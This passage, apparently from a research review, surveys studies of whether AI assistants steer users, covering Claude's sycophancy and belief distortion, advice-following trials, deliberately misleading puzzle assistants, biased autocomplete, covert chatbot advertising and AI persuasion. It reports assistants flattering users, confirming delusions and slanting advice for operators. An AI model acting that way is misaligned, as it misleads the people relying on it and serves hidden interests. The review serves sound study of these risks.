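Anthropic's researchers then identified the kinds of pushback that made Claude give way, wrote artificial relationship scenarios around them, and used these to train new models. They gave the new models the opening parts of real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic, and graded how each one continued. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved in other domains too. Anthropic does not credit the new training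 data with the whole improvement, because much else changed between the two models.

Anthropic announced this change and made it for users' benefit, so it was tuning rather than steering. But an operator with worse motives could use the same tools, and the effect's spread to other domains suggests that training on one kind of question can alter advice on many others.

The transcripts show little about how much people relied on Claude's advice. In 22% of cases, people mentioned another source of support, such as family, friends, a professional or a website. People in the other 78% may also have had such sources without mentioning them. Some told Claude they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. The high-stakes questions included medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell whether Claude changed anyone's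 mind, or whom these people would have asked instead.

### Distorted beliefs, judgements and actions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, for signs that the conversations were reducing people's control over their own lives. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The paper defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

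They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort her beliefs by persuading her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might distort her value judgement by pressuring her to accept that economic needs outweigh the environment. Or she might see the matter clearly but, short of time, let the assistant write her public comment, which might not reflect her position.

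A transcript seldom shows what someone really values or what they did afterwards, so the study mainly measures the potential for distortion. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a patient's position with a doctor, who both explains the illness and controls the prescriptions. A doctor in that position could mislead the patient, but most don't.

One Claude model screened the conversations and selected 110,233 of them, about 7%. A stronger Claude model graded these from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion, and the researchers then grouped machine-written summaries to find common patterns.

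| Distortion of | What counts as severe | Most common mechanism | What users typically did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | Emphatic agreement with something the user already believed | Sought confirmation and built on it, often with growing claims |
| Value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the assistant | Verdicts on the character of partners, relatives or colleagues | Asked for verdicts and rarely disputed them |
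| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Complete scripts for messages to other people | Asked for scripts and accepted them, with somewhat more resistance |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe distortion of beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues point out that, at the 0.076% rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still produce about 76,000 severe distortions of belief.

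Potential for distortion was more common in conversations on personal subjects. Counting both moderate and severe cases, it appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations. The overall rate is low partly because people use Claude so much for programming, and it might well be higher for an assistant used mainly for personal matters.

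These rates may be imprecise. To check the grading model, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. The model gave the same grade 74% of the time and came within one step 96% of the time. That is respectable agreement for describing broad patterns, but a weak basis for counting very rare events. If the model wrongly graded one in a hundred of the screened conversations as severe distortions of belief, it would create about 1,100 false cases, nearly as many as the study's total estimate of about 1,140 for that category. The study can also undercount, because its first screen discarded roughly 12% of the moderate and severe cases in a separate test. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the results as high-precision estimates.

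The researchers did find some evidence of actual distortion. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, for instance by ending a relationship, filing documents or confronting supposed conspirators, and most continued to hold those beliefs. In another 0.018%, users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such cases for value judgements. They consider these rates a lower bound, since someone who regrets taking advice may never return to mention it. But they tested the classifiers that detected these cases on only a handful of examples, and even the confirmed cases are based on what users typed in the same conversation, with no follow-up to see what happened.

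The study also tracked change over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more frequent, with a sharp rise around June 2025. This roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise continued over several months, which the release alone would not explain. A shift toward riskier subjects does not fully explain it either, because rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to disclose their troubles. Claude may also have made fewer simple mistakes, so that complaints about mistakes dwindled and personal conversations became a larger share of the ratings. Sharma and colleagues do not choose between these explanations, and the trend may not hold for users who do not rate conversations.

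Users rated conversations with potential for distortion more favourably than average, and this held for all three kinds of distortion. They also gave favourable ratings when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but lower ratings when they had acted on advice and regretted it. Apparently people object to bad influence when they notice it, and distorted beliefs are harder to notice. The ratings apply to whole conversations, though, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

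Sharma and colleagues tested whether training would reward the same behaviour. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and scored them with an Anthropic preference model, a system that rates candidate answers during training. Selecting the highest-scoring answers did not much change the share of disempowering replies. So there is some evidence that users reward this behaviour, but none that Anthropic's training amplifies it and little that the training corrects it.

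These distortions mostly don't push people in the same direction, as steering a population would require. Claude supported one user's suspicion that the neighbours were spying and another's feeling of being chosen by God. Relationship advice may be an exception. In the severe cases, Claude repeatedly called partners toxic or abusive and told users to leave. If it did so more often than the facts justified, it would be pushing many couples in the same direction. The study can't show whether it did, because it has only the users' accounts of their partners.

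### Authority projection

The closest documented pattern to submission is what Sharma and colleagues call authority projection, in which a user treats the assistant as a superior or definitive authority. In mild cases, the user calls the assistant the expert on a particular subject. In moderate cases, the user regularly places its judgement above their own. In severe cases, the user explicitly submits to it, as in one of the study's illustrative phrases, "I submit to your wisdom completely".

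Some of these users called the assistant "Master", "guru" or "Daddy" over a hundred or more exchanges. They asked permission to eat or sleep, told it that it knew better than they did, and asked it what to do about money, relationships and their safety. In a group of spiritual conversations, some users set aside their own judgement on marriage and career changes because they believed the assistant was a divine guide. Others promised in advance to do whatever it decided.

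Sharma and colleagues classify authority projection as an amplifying factor, a condition that may make distortion more likely, rather than as a distortion itself. Their data are consistent with this. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, those with strong authority projection or strong emotional attachment were the most likely to show that distortion had actually happened. This is a correlation, and it could arise because people already in difficulty are more inclined both to look for an authority to follow and to act rashly.

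The pattern was rare, and the counts probably exaggerate it. The researchers analysed the roles in 539 conversations, about one in 2,800 of the sample. The most common role was an expert or mentor, which may just be an enthusiastic way of asking for help. The classifier counted the next most common group by mistake, because these users had made the assistant call *them* master. Some of the remaining conversations were creative or sexual role-play, in which a person may only be acting out obedience. In others, the word "master" appeared only in code comments. Excluding all these cases leaves a small number of people who seem sincere in their deference.

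Even the sincere cases do not show submission as defined earlier. They show deference across many parts of life, but each transcript covers one conversation, and nobody tested whether these users would keep obeying after the assistant gave them plainly bad advice. Many of the moderate cases are evidence against submission, since users who said they trusted the assistant still corrected its errors and sometimes rejected its recommendations.

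A related pattern, reliance and dependency, was more common, appearing at a moderate or severe level in 3,850 conversations. In one illustrative example, a user asked whether to shower or eat first. Most of these users had some human support, with gaps, but about a quarter had none they could use, because friends and family were absent or estranged or the user had rejected them. The argument that people can check an assistant against their other sources is weakest for that quarter.

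Users generally set up the hierarchy themselves by assigning the titles and asking for orders, and there is no sign that anyone steered the advice or gained from it. Signs of submission are therefore poor evidence that somebody is steering an assistant. But they do show that anyone who took control of an assistant would find some users already willing to obey it. Sharma and colleagues could study only single transcripts because of privacy rules, and they recommend that future studies follow users across conversations and interview them.

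## Trials of whether people follow AI advice

Researchers have had some volunteers take advice from an assistant, then compared what they later did, or said they did, with the answers of a control group. The results bear on c in the earlier arithmetic, the chance that a changed recommendation changes what a person does. That example used an invented value of one in ten.

### What people say they did

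The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran the largest of these trials, described in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem of their own with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A control group, about one participant in nine, talked to the same model about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, roughly 95% of participants returned and reported whether they had followed the advice.

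Among those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had. In the control group, 59.5% said the same.

The model also gave advice in the hobby chats used as a control, without being instructed to, and well over half of those participants said they had followed it. Discussing a personal problem raised that share by 16 percentage points, to 75.6%. Much of the 75.6% may therefore reflect how readily people say yes when asked whether they followed advice, or how easy the advice was to take, rather than a willingness to do what an assistant tells them about their health or marriage.

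Even those 16 points don't measure how much advice changed what people did, because both groups received advice. Someone who already planned to phone her sister counts as having followed the advice if the model told her to do so. To estimate c, researchers would have to randomly give people with similar problems opposite recommendations and then compare what they did. Luettgau and colleagues were asking a different question, so their 75.6% can't be used as an estimate of c, which is probably much lower.

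Self-reports can also be inaccurate or incomplete. People forget what an assistant told them three weeks ago, and a person who received ten suggestions and tried one may honestly answer yes. Some want to please the researchers. People who said they had followed the advice also rated it about one point higher, on a five-point scale, for making them feel better, and the gap was just as large for hobby advice. This pattern is consistent with a desire to please, and Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that the same people may be inclined to report both things because they think the study expects it.

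The researchers also varied the model's instructions. Neither emphasising safety nor asking for concrete actions reliably changed how many people said they followed the advice. Giving the model the participant's demographic details and questionnaire answers raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, though the gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about eight points. Luettgau and colleagues suspect the gain could be larger for a commercial assistant with a memory of hundreds of conversations, but they did not test this.

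The paper's most worrying conclusion is that users do not rely less on an assistant when more depends on its advice, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper suggests. A language model graded how consequential, reversible and time-consuming the main piece of advice in each conversation was, and more than 60% of people reported following even high-stakes advice. However, the estimate pointed toward people following advice less when the stakes were higher, and its uncertainty range only just included no effect. Most participants had also brought fairly minor problems, so the trial had few chances to observe a dangerous decision.

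The researchers measured no lasting benefit from the advice. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had chatted about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. In each condition, between 6% and 8% of participants showed a meaningful worsening in symptoms of depression or anxiety. People will apparently report acting on an assistant's advice even when it leaves them no better off than a chat about hobbies would.

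The advice also did little harm, partly because the researchers had added a filter that checked each reply and made the model rewrite any that looked harmful. When they later reviewed the flagged replies, they judged 0.09% of all messages potentially harmful, and calculated that 22 participants would have seen at least one without the filter. The trial therefore shows only that people reported following mostly sensible advice from an adviser with no agenda, not whether they would have followed bad advice.

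### What people did with real money

A smaller trial, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), observed a decision directly. The researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize each would keep and how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation, promising to carry out the winner's decision. Some participants first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided alone. Of the 572 people in the final sample, about 150 served as advisers and roughly 420 made the choice.

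Participants gave the AI adviser an average of 5.6 out of 7 for trustworthiness, against 4.4 for the human advisers, and rated its advice as more convincing and of higher quality. Each of these gaps was large, close to a full standard deviation. The AI also wrote about eight times as many words and more often gave reasons for its recommendation. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference in *When AI Gives Advice*. They asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and fitness coaches, to judge replies to posts about self-discipline without knowing who had written them. These judges ranked the replies of two OpenAI models above the most popular human replies from the discussion site Reddit.

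The donations didn't follow the ratings. People who had talked to the AI gave an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 for those who had talked to another person and £30.40 for those who had decided alone, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Participants with an AI adviser reported that the advice had changed their minds somewhat more than those with a human adviser reported, though this difference disappeared when the researchers counted only people who believed that their human adviser was human. If Maier and colleagues had relied on questionnaires, they would have reported that the AI had much more influence.

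However, the lack of a significant difference does not show that the AI had no effect. The AI group gave £4.60 less on average than those who decided alone, and a rough calculation from the published figures gives a plausible range from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1. The trial was too small to rule out a fall in charitable giving of a tenth of the prize, which would matter a great deal if millions of people consulted an AI adviser. In a test of the evidence for no effect, the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if the AI made no difference as if it did.

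The design may also have made participants less willing to follow advice. Those with an adviser first entered a provisional amount, which strongly predicted their final choice. They may have been reluctant to abandon a figure they had just named. Many people who consult an assistant at home haven't yet committed to an answer.

When Maier and colleagues asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts, whether they told it to answer as a participant or as an adviser. In live conversations, when it suggested an amount, the average was about £37, almost identical to the human advisers' £36. The human advisers resembled the people they advised because they came from the same pool of volunteers. Maier and colleagues think the model came to resemble the people it advised by accommodating each user's point of view.

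The model appeared to lean toward giving everything away, but most of that lean disappeared when it talked with someone who had other ideas. So the trial didn't test how users respond to an adviser that keeps pushing them to be generous. A tester who had only asked the model directly would have wrongly predicted a large push toward charity.

### Advice that agrees

This accommodation is close to sycophancy, which Maier and colleagues also measured. The AI affirmed what the user was doing or planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. The AI never openly challenged a user, and human advisers did so in only 3% of conversations.

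*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) shows that sycophantic advice can weaken people's intentions to act for the benefit of someone they are in conflict with, according to the summary in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). For example, a man who has quarrelled with his brother may be less inclined to make peace if an AI tells him he was right all along. The result concerns intentions, and the donation trial showed that what people say about advice can differ from what they do after receiving it.

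Maier and colleagues also object to how Cheng and colleagues compared AI with human advisers. Most of the human advice came from Reddit, where people expect to argue, so almost any polite adviser would seem sycophantic by comparison. The same objection applies to the other study that compared AI with Reddit replies. Maier and colleagues avoided this problem by giving human and AI advisers the same task and similar instructions, and still found the AI far more agreeable. The gap between 87% and 47% is therefore better evidence that assistants flatter more than people do, although it comes from one model and one kind of decision.

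Sycophancy could also help explain why average donations barely moved. An adviser that reinforces people's existing inclinations, whether generous or cautious, would make them less likely to reconsider but leave the average unchanged, so comparing averages would not reveal this effect.

For both kinds of adviser, participants who found the advice more agreeable were also less likely to think that the adviser had tried to manipulate them. The correlation was moderate, about 0.4 in size, and it doesn't show which came first. But it suggests that someone who wanted to steer users would arouse less suspicion if the assistant agreed with users on most things.

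### Learning to distrust a wrong adviser

The strongest evidence that people defer to bad advice comes from puzzles. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant secretly instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or not.

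During the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one for the wrong answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback. On the fifth question, the assistant always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often the participant switched to its answer.

| Fifth question | Assistant's record | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
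|---|---|---|---|
| Participant was unsure | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Participant was unsure | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Participant was confidently right | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Participant was confidently right | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The figures for unsure participants come from two separate experiments with 123 and 128 American students. The figures for confident participants come from a third experiment, with 420 students, which offers the fairer comparison because it randomly assigned who received feedback. In that experiment, the assistant always argued for a wrong answer on the fifth question, to participants who already had the right one. When participants had been told about four earlier errors, it persuaded only 21% of them, which was not reliably more than would have switched by chance. Without feedback, it persuaded 48%. The helpful assistant persuaded 38%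 without feedback, which was not significantly different, so participants who received no feedback treated the two assistants much alike.

Feedback reduced trust in the bad assistant, but it also seems to have made people more likely to believe a previously accurate assistant when it was wrong. Participants in one group had seen official confirmation that the assistant was right four times in a row. When it then argued for something false, 67% of them gave up a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of, compared with 38% in the corresponding group without feedback. Jones and colleagues tested the overall pattern rather than this gap alone, but the gap fits the mechanism Barnes described, in which an adviser gains trust on questions that users can check and exploits it on questions they can't.

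However, an assistant hardly needs to earn that trust. In a fourth experiment, with adults recruited online, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it in their first conversation, before it had any track record, compared with 50% for human persuaders. The researchers conclude that people start with high trust in these systems and lose it only when something proves the system wrong.

Some participants noticed that the unhelpful assistant was unreliable and followed it anyway. Those who received feedback in the first experiment rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% adopted its answer on a question they were unsure about. There were only two options, so anyone who had spotted the pattern could have chosen the opposite answer. Participants were also about as likely to attribute the bad advice to honest error as to deliberate deception, although the assistant had been instructed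 to mislead them.

Of all these results, the 61% comes closest to submission, because those people kept deferring after they had good reason to stop, but it still falls some way short. They deferred on one puzzle in one session, about something they barely had an opinion on, and confident participants mostly stopped deferring. Nobody paid them for right answers, so they lost nothing by being wrong. Jones and colleagues also measured their answers immediately, so they don't know whether the new beliefs lasted.

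A conversation persuaded people far more than a bare recommendation did. In the third experiment, 17% of participants who saw only a single line stating which answer was correct switched on the fifth question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Across the experiments, an assistant that began by flattering participants was more likely to persuade them, though the researchers did not randomly assign flattery. Participants who said they enjoyed hard thinking resisted somewhat better than others, but those who said they knew the field did not.

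### Why life rarely marks the answers

Outside a laboratory, people rarely get feedback as clear as this. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly consult an assistant about things they don't know, which makes its errors hard to notice. The results of financial, dietary or career advice may take months or years to appear, and people may never find out whether advice on a personal or political question was good. Results also have many causes, so an applicant who doesn't get a job can't tell whether to blame the assistant's advice on her letter, the other candidates or the interviewer's mood.

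The warehouse worker who asked about the strike faces all of these difficulties. Suppose she stays at work, and the strike ends after two weeks with a small raise. She cannot know whether the strike would have won more if she had joined, or whether the company would have replaced her. If the assistant didn't mention the strike fund, she may not discover the omission from anything that happens afterwards. A colleague might tell her about the fund, giving her the kind of feedback that the experimenters gave on screen.

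Jones and colleagues tested only two extremes, giving people an authoritative answer after every question or no feedback at all, but real feedback is often partial. If an assistant gives someone the wrong opening hours for a pharmacy, they discover the mistake within the hour. Nobody has yet shown whether such small, scattered corrections are enough to make people wary of AI advice on larger questions.

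People do reject some advice without being told it is wrong. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, ran three studies of how people revise their moral judgements after receiving advice from a language model. In the first, on everyday moral dilemmas, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI ones but were equally persuaded by both. In the third, the model's recommendation came with good reasons, no reasons or patently absurd ones. Good reasons made the advice no more persuasive than giving no reasons, while absurd reasons seemed to make it less persuasive.

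Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge an AI's moral advice one reply at a time, without relying on its past performance, and accept whatever seems good enough. Jones's participants who received no feedback also ignored the assistant's record, because they had no sure way to know it. Judging each reply separately offers some protection against nonsense, but much less against the slanted answer about the strike, which contains six true and reasonable-sounding sentences. These studies measured judgements rather than conduct, and people may revise a verdict on a dilemma more easily than their own plans.

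### Five days with the same adviser

All the trials so far involved a single session with an adviser, whereas many people consult the same assistant every day. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The daily topics included setting boundaries and repairing a strained relationship. One version of the model had a memory of earlier sessions, another had a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire, and a third, the control, had no information about the user.

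The two personalised versions mostly had no more effect on users than the control model, which suggests that knowing about a person does not give an adviser strong influence over them. Users felt no closer to the personalised versions than to the control. In a final task, the model suggested new uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants believed that their bonus depended partly on submitting plausible ones. Those who had used a personalised model accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others. Users of the model with a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating.

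After the first day, users of both personalised models were less inclined to take the advice than users of the control model, whereas the British trial found a small gain from personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found it intrusive when a model seemed to know them before they had built any rapport. That can't fully explain the result, because the model with a memory had nothing stored on the first day. As the researchers note, its instructions already differed from the control model's, and the wording may have put people off. The two trials give little reason to think that the amount of personal information in a questionnaire makes an adviser much more influential, though neither tested an assistant with access to years of someone's email.

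Time had a more consistent effect. Over the five days, all three groups came to see their model as more competent and useful, felt closer to it, and became more willing to take its advice. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the model for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Participants in the control and memory groups had become less comfortable asking people. Those whose model had a questionnaire profile remained about as comfortable asking friends and experts as before, though only the result for experts was statistically clear.

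A drop in willingness to consult other people would matter to the risk of steering, because friends and experts are the most likely to notice that an assistant's advice is slanted. But every group in this study talked to an AI. Without a group that talked to people or to no one that week, the researchers can't be sure that the AI caused the changes over time. Answering the same questionnaire repeatedly, or thinking about one's relationships for five days, might have had a similar effect. Participants also rated their own comfort with consulting others, and nobody checked whether they did so less often.

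### Why the results differ

The trials gave the AI adviser different tasks and measured different outcomes, so their results conflict less than they appear to. Luettgau and colleagues describe AI advisers as highly influential, while the donation trial detected no influence on behaviour and the puzzle experiments found a large influence on answers.

| Trial | The adviser's task | What the researchers counted |
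|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Help with a problem the participant chose | Participants' reports, weeks later, that they had followed the advice |
| Maier and colleagues | Discuss how to divide a prize | The division that participants chose |
| Jones and colleagues | Argue for an assigned answer, true or false | Switches to that answer |
| Landes and colleagues | Recommend a moral judgement | Revised judgements |
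| Akbulut and colleagues | Discuss relationships every day | Mainly participants' ratings of the advice and the adviser |

Part of the gap comes from how the studies measured influence. Many people report following advice even when it is about a hobby, and how favourably people view an adviser is a poor guide to how much it influences them. Maier's participants trusted the AI more than they trusted people, and Landes's participants trusted it less, but in neither study did the AI influence participants measurably more or less than a human adviser did.

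The stakes probably matter too, though no trial deliberately varied them. Participants lost nothing by changing an answer about a billiard ball, but those who chose to donate would give up real money if they won a lottery, and they had a preference about this before they heard any advice. The puzzles also had correct answers, so it was sensible for someone who was unsure to defer to an adviser that seemed to know more. No adviser had comparable expertise on how much of the prize a participant wanted to keep. Many requests for guidance mix the two kinds of question. The law on replacing strikers is a matter of fact, on which the warehouse worker would be wise to defer, but only she can decide how much risk she is willing to take. A slanted account of the law could change her decision without appearing to affect her preferences.

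Probably the most important difference is whether the adviser pushed. In the puzzle experiments, the assistant was instructed to win, and it argued against the participant's answer every time on the question that counted. In the donation trial, the assistant was instructed only to discuss the decision and stay on the subject, and it drifted toward whatever the user already had in mind. Its failure to change donations is therefore weak evidence about an assistant that an operator has instructed to change them. The puzzle results are equally weak evidence about whether a determined assistant could change decisions about donations, jobs or marriages. To test the effect of pushing, researchers could repeat the donation trial with one assistant instructed to argue for giving £10 and another instructed to argue for giving £90. The difference between the two groups' donations would come from the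 push, and it would be the first figure in this line of research that could reasonably be used as an estimate of c.

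## Trials of whether a tilted assistant changes views and choices

Most of the advisers in the trials above did not favor a side. Other researchers have tested assistants that do, ranging from those that write unintentionally slanted summaries to chatbots instructed to win an argument. The largest of these trials tested open persuasion, so there is less evidence about hidden persuasion, which steering would require.

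### A lean nobody intended

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and a series of student protests in 1968 that led to the first ethnic studies departments. Some participants read summaries taken from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had told only to act as a historian and teacher. Two more groups read GPT-4o summaries that the researchers had framed in liberal or conservative terms. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

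Wikipedia readers averaged 3.47, and readers of the default AI summaries averaged 3.57. The difference is 2.5% of the scale's range. It corresponds to a Cohen's d of 0.14. This measure divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual answers, and researchers often use it to compare results from different scales. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the AI summaries would be more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference.

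Deliberately liberal summaries raised the average to 3.67, about twice the effect of the default summaries, and conservative summaries lowered it to 3.36. The liberal framing affected liberals, moderates and conservatives, while the conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives.

The result for the default summaries is fragile. When Shu and colleagues divided readers by ideology, they found no significant effect in any of the three groups, and a further analysis moderately supported there being no effect. The trial found that GPT-4o's summaries left readers slightly more liberal than Wikipedia's did, but it had no group that read nothing, so it can't show which of the two was closer to neutral. The researchers asked for opinions right after the reading and report no follow-up.

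Still, the trial shows that an accurate text can shift opinion a little even when nobody intended it to. If the warehouse worker's assistant had the same lean, it might make her slightly more sympathetic to strikes, the opposite of what her employer would want.

Default summaries may also reduce political slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) audited 41,331 summaries by the assistants in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet, covering articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. It found the summaries less politically biased than the articles, but did not measure their effect on readers. The result suggests that judging any default tilt depends on the comparison, because a summary that is balanced compared with the newspaper it replaces could still be slanted compared with an encyclopedia.

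### A slant hidden in a tool

Researchers have also deliberately slanted AI text that did not appear to be meant to persuade. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people who saw a slanted AI summary above or among their search results reported attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to the summary's position than people who saw no summary. Placing the summary at the top of the page rather than in the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes but not on intentions.

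A writing assistant is even less noticeable, because its suggestions appear inside the user's own sentences. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments, with 2,582 people in total, in which people wrote about issues such as standardised testing in schools, the death penalty and voting rights for felons. An assistant suggested ways to complete their sentences, and the researchers had biased its suggestions toward one side. In both experiments, a survey after the task showed that the views of people who had used the assistant had moved toward that side.

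*Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, an article on the news site Particle.news, reports that opinions shifted by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, and that people's views moved even when they didn't accept the suggested text. If this second-hand figure is right, the shift was about five times as large as the one from the default history summaries. But the two trials covered different issues, and nobody had deliberately biased the default summaries.

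Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and didn't notice that their views had changed. Discussing an earlier version of the research in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), Naaman said that writing with the assistant "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded", because people believe they are expressing their own thoughts. At the time, the group was starting to investigate how long the effect lasts.

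The researchers told some participants before the task that the assistant might be biased, and told others afterwards that it had been, but neither message reduced the shift. This surprised the team, because similar warnings have protected people against misinformation in other research.

A likely explanation is that people can't tell from a general warning what to correct. Someone who learns that an assistant is biased still has to work out which arguments it left out, and may think the ones it supplied are good. In the puzzle experiments described earlier, by contrast, people became warier of a bad adviser when they learned that particular answers were wrong. A notice that an assistant may be biased would probably give the warehouse worker little protection, and less than telling her about the strike fund would.

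*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, in Science News, raises the possibility that a biased model used by many people could sway a whole population's position on a policy. The experiments support the first step of that argument by showing that a common bias can push many individuals the same way. They don't show that the shift lasts through later conversations with people who disagree.

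### Advertisements inside the answer

Covert advertising resembles steering more closely, because it serves someone other than the user. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that guessed a user's interests from the conversation, picked a relevant product and worked it into the reply. They told participants the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants used it for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, then chatted freely for some time.

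The 179 people in the final sample saw no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements, or advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link. Half of each condition used GPT-4o and half used the older GPT-3.5. In the advertising groups, products came up about eight times per conversation. Between 67% and 88% of participants in these groups noticed products or brands, but many didn't recognise them as advertising. One said the chatbot seemed to be "just giving suggestions".

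Participants rated the GPT-4o version with unlabelled advertisements highest for credibility, helpfulness and relevance, above the version with no advertisements. Once they learned of the advertising, they tended to call it manipulative and intrusive. About half of those who could have seen the advertising label didn't notice it, and only three or four people clicked on it. Some of those who realised the chatbot was advertising asked it to stop.

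The model scored about as well with advertisements as without them on four of six sets of test questions, and two to three percentage points lower on the other two, which covered general knowledge and programming. Users would have had trouble detecting the advertising from an increase in mistakes.

These results are much stronger evidence about detection than about influence. Tang and colleagues recorded ratings, comments and clicks during a single session, and only seven participants clicked on any link the chatbot gave them. In the advertising groups, 27 of 119 people asked about a promoted product, which shows interest but not that they bought anything. The groups were also very small. A comparison between two groups of 30 can reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.7 standard deviations, five times the size of the default effect in the history trial. Such a study could easily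 miss a subtle effect on buying that might be worth a great deal to an advertiser reaching a hundred million users.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro gave a model sponsored books to recommend. Without an instruction to persuade, it described sponsored and other books in much the same way. When told to persuade, it used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others. It also wrote about 67 more words on each sponsored book and more often added caveats to the rest. An assistant could use the same methods to favor one course of action over another without saying anything false, for example by writing a warm paragraph about staying at work and a cautious line about joining a strike.

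### What makes an open persuader effective

In the largest trials, the assistant was told to argue openly for a position. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

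The persuasive conditions moved opinion by 9.4 points on average. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved it by 11.8 points, and the August 2024 version by 8.6. Both versions were thought to be the same size, so the difference apparently came from how OpenAI had fine-tuned them. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power as the largest model of the time would add only 1.6 points. They do not suggest that OpenAI was trying to make GPT-4o more persuasive, but a routine update to a popular assistant can evidently change its influence more than a tenfold increase in computing power would.

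Fine-tuning also made weaker models more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of twelve possible replies would most change a person's mind, and used it to choose each reply from a small open model that can run on a laptop. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An organisation without a large model could therefore build a persuasive assistant, but it would still lack an established assistant's audience.

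Personal information added little. Giving models a person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some cases their age, gender, education and politics, raised the effect by 0.43 points on average. This fits the weak and inconsistent effects of personalisation in the advice trials.

Providing a large quantity of information worked best. The researchers compared eight instructions, including ones to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or listen carefully before arguing. The instruction to present facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

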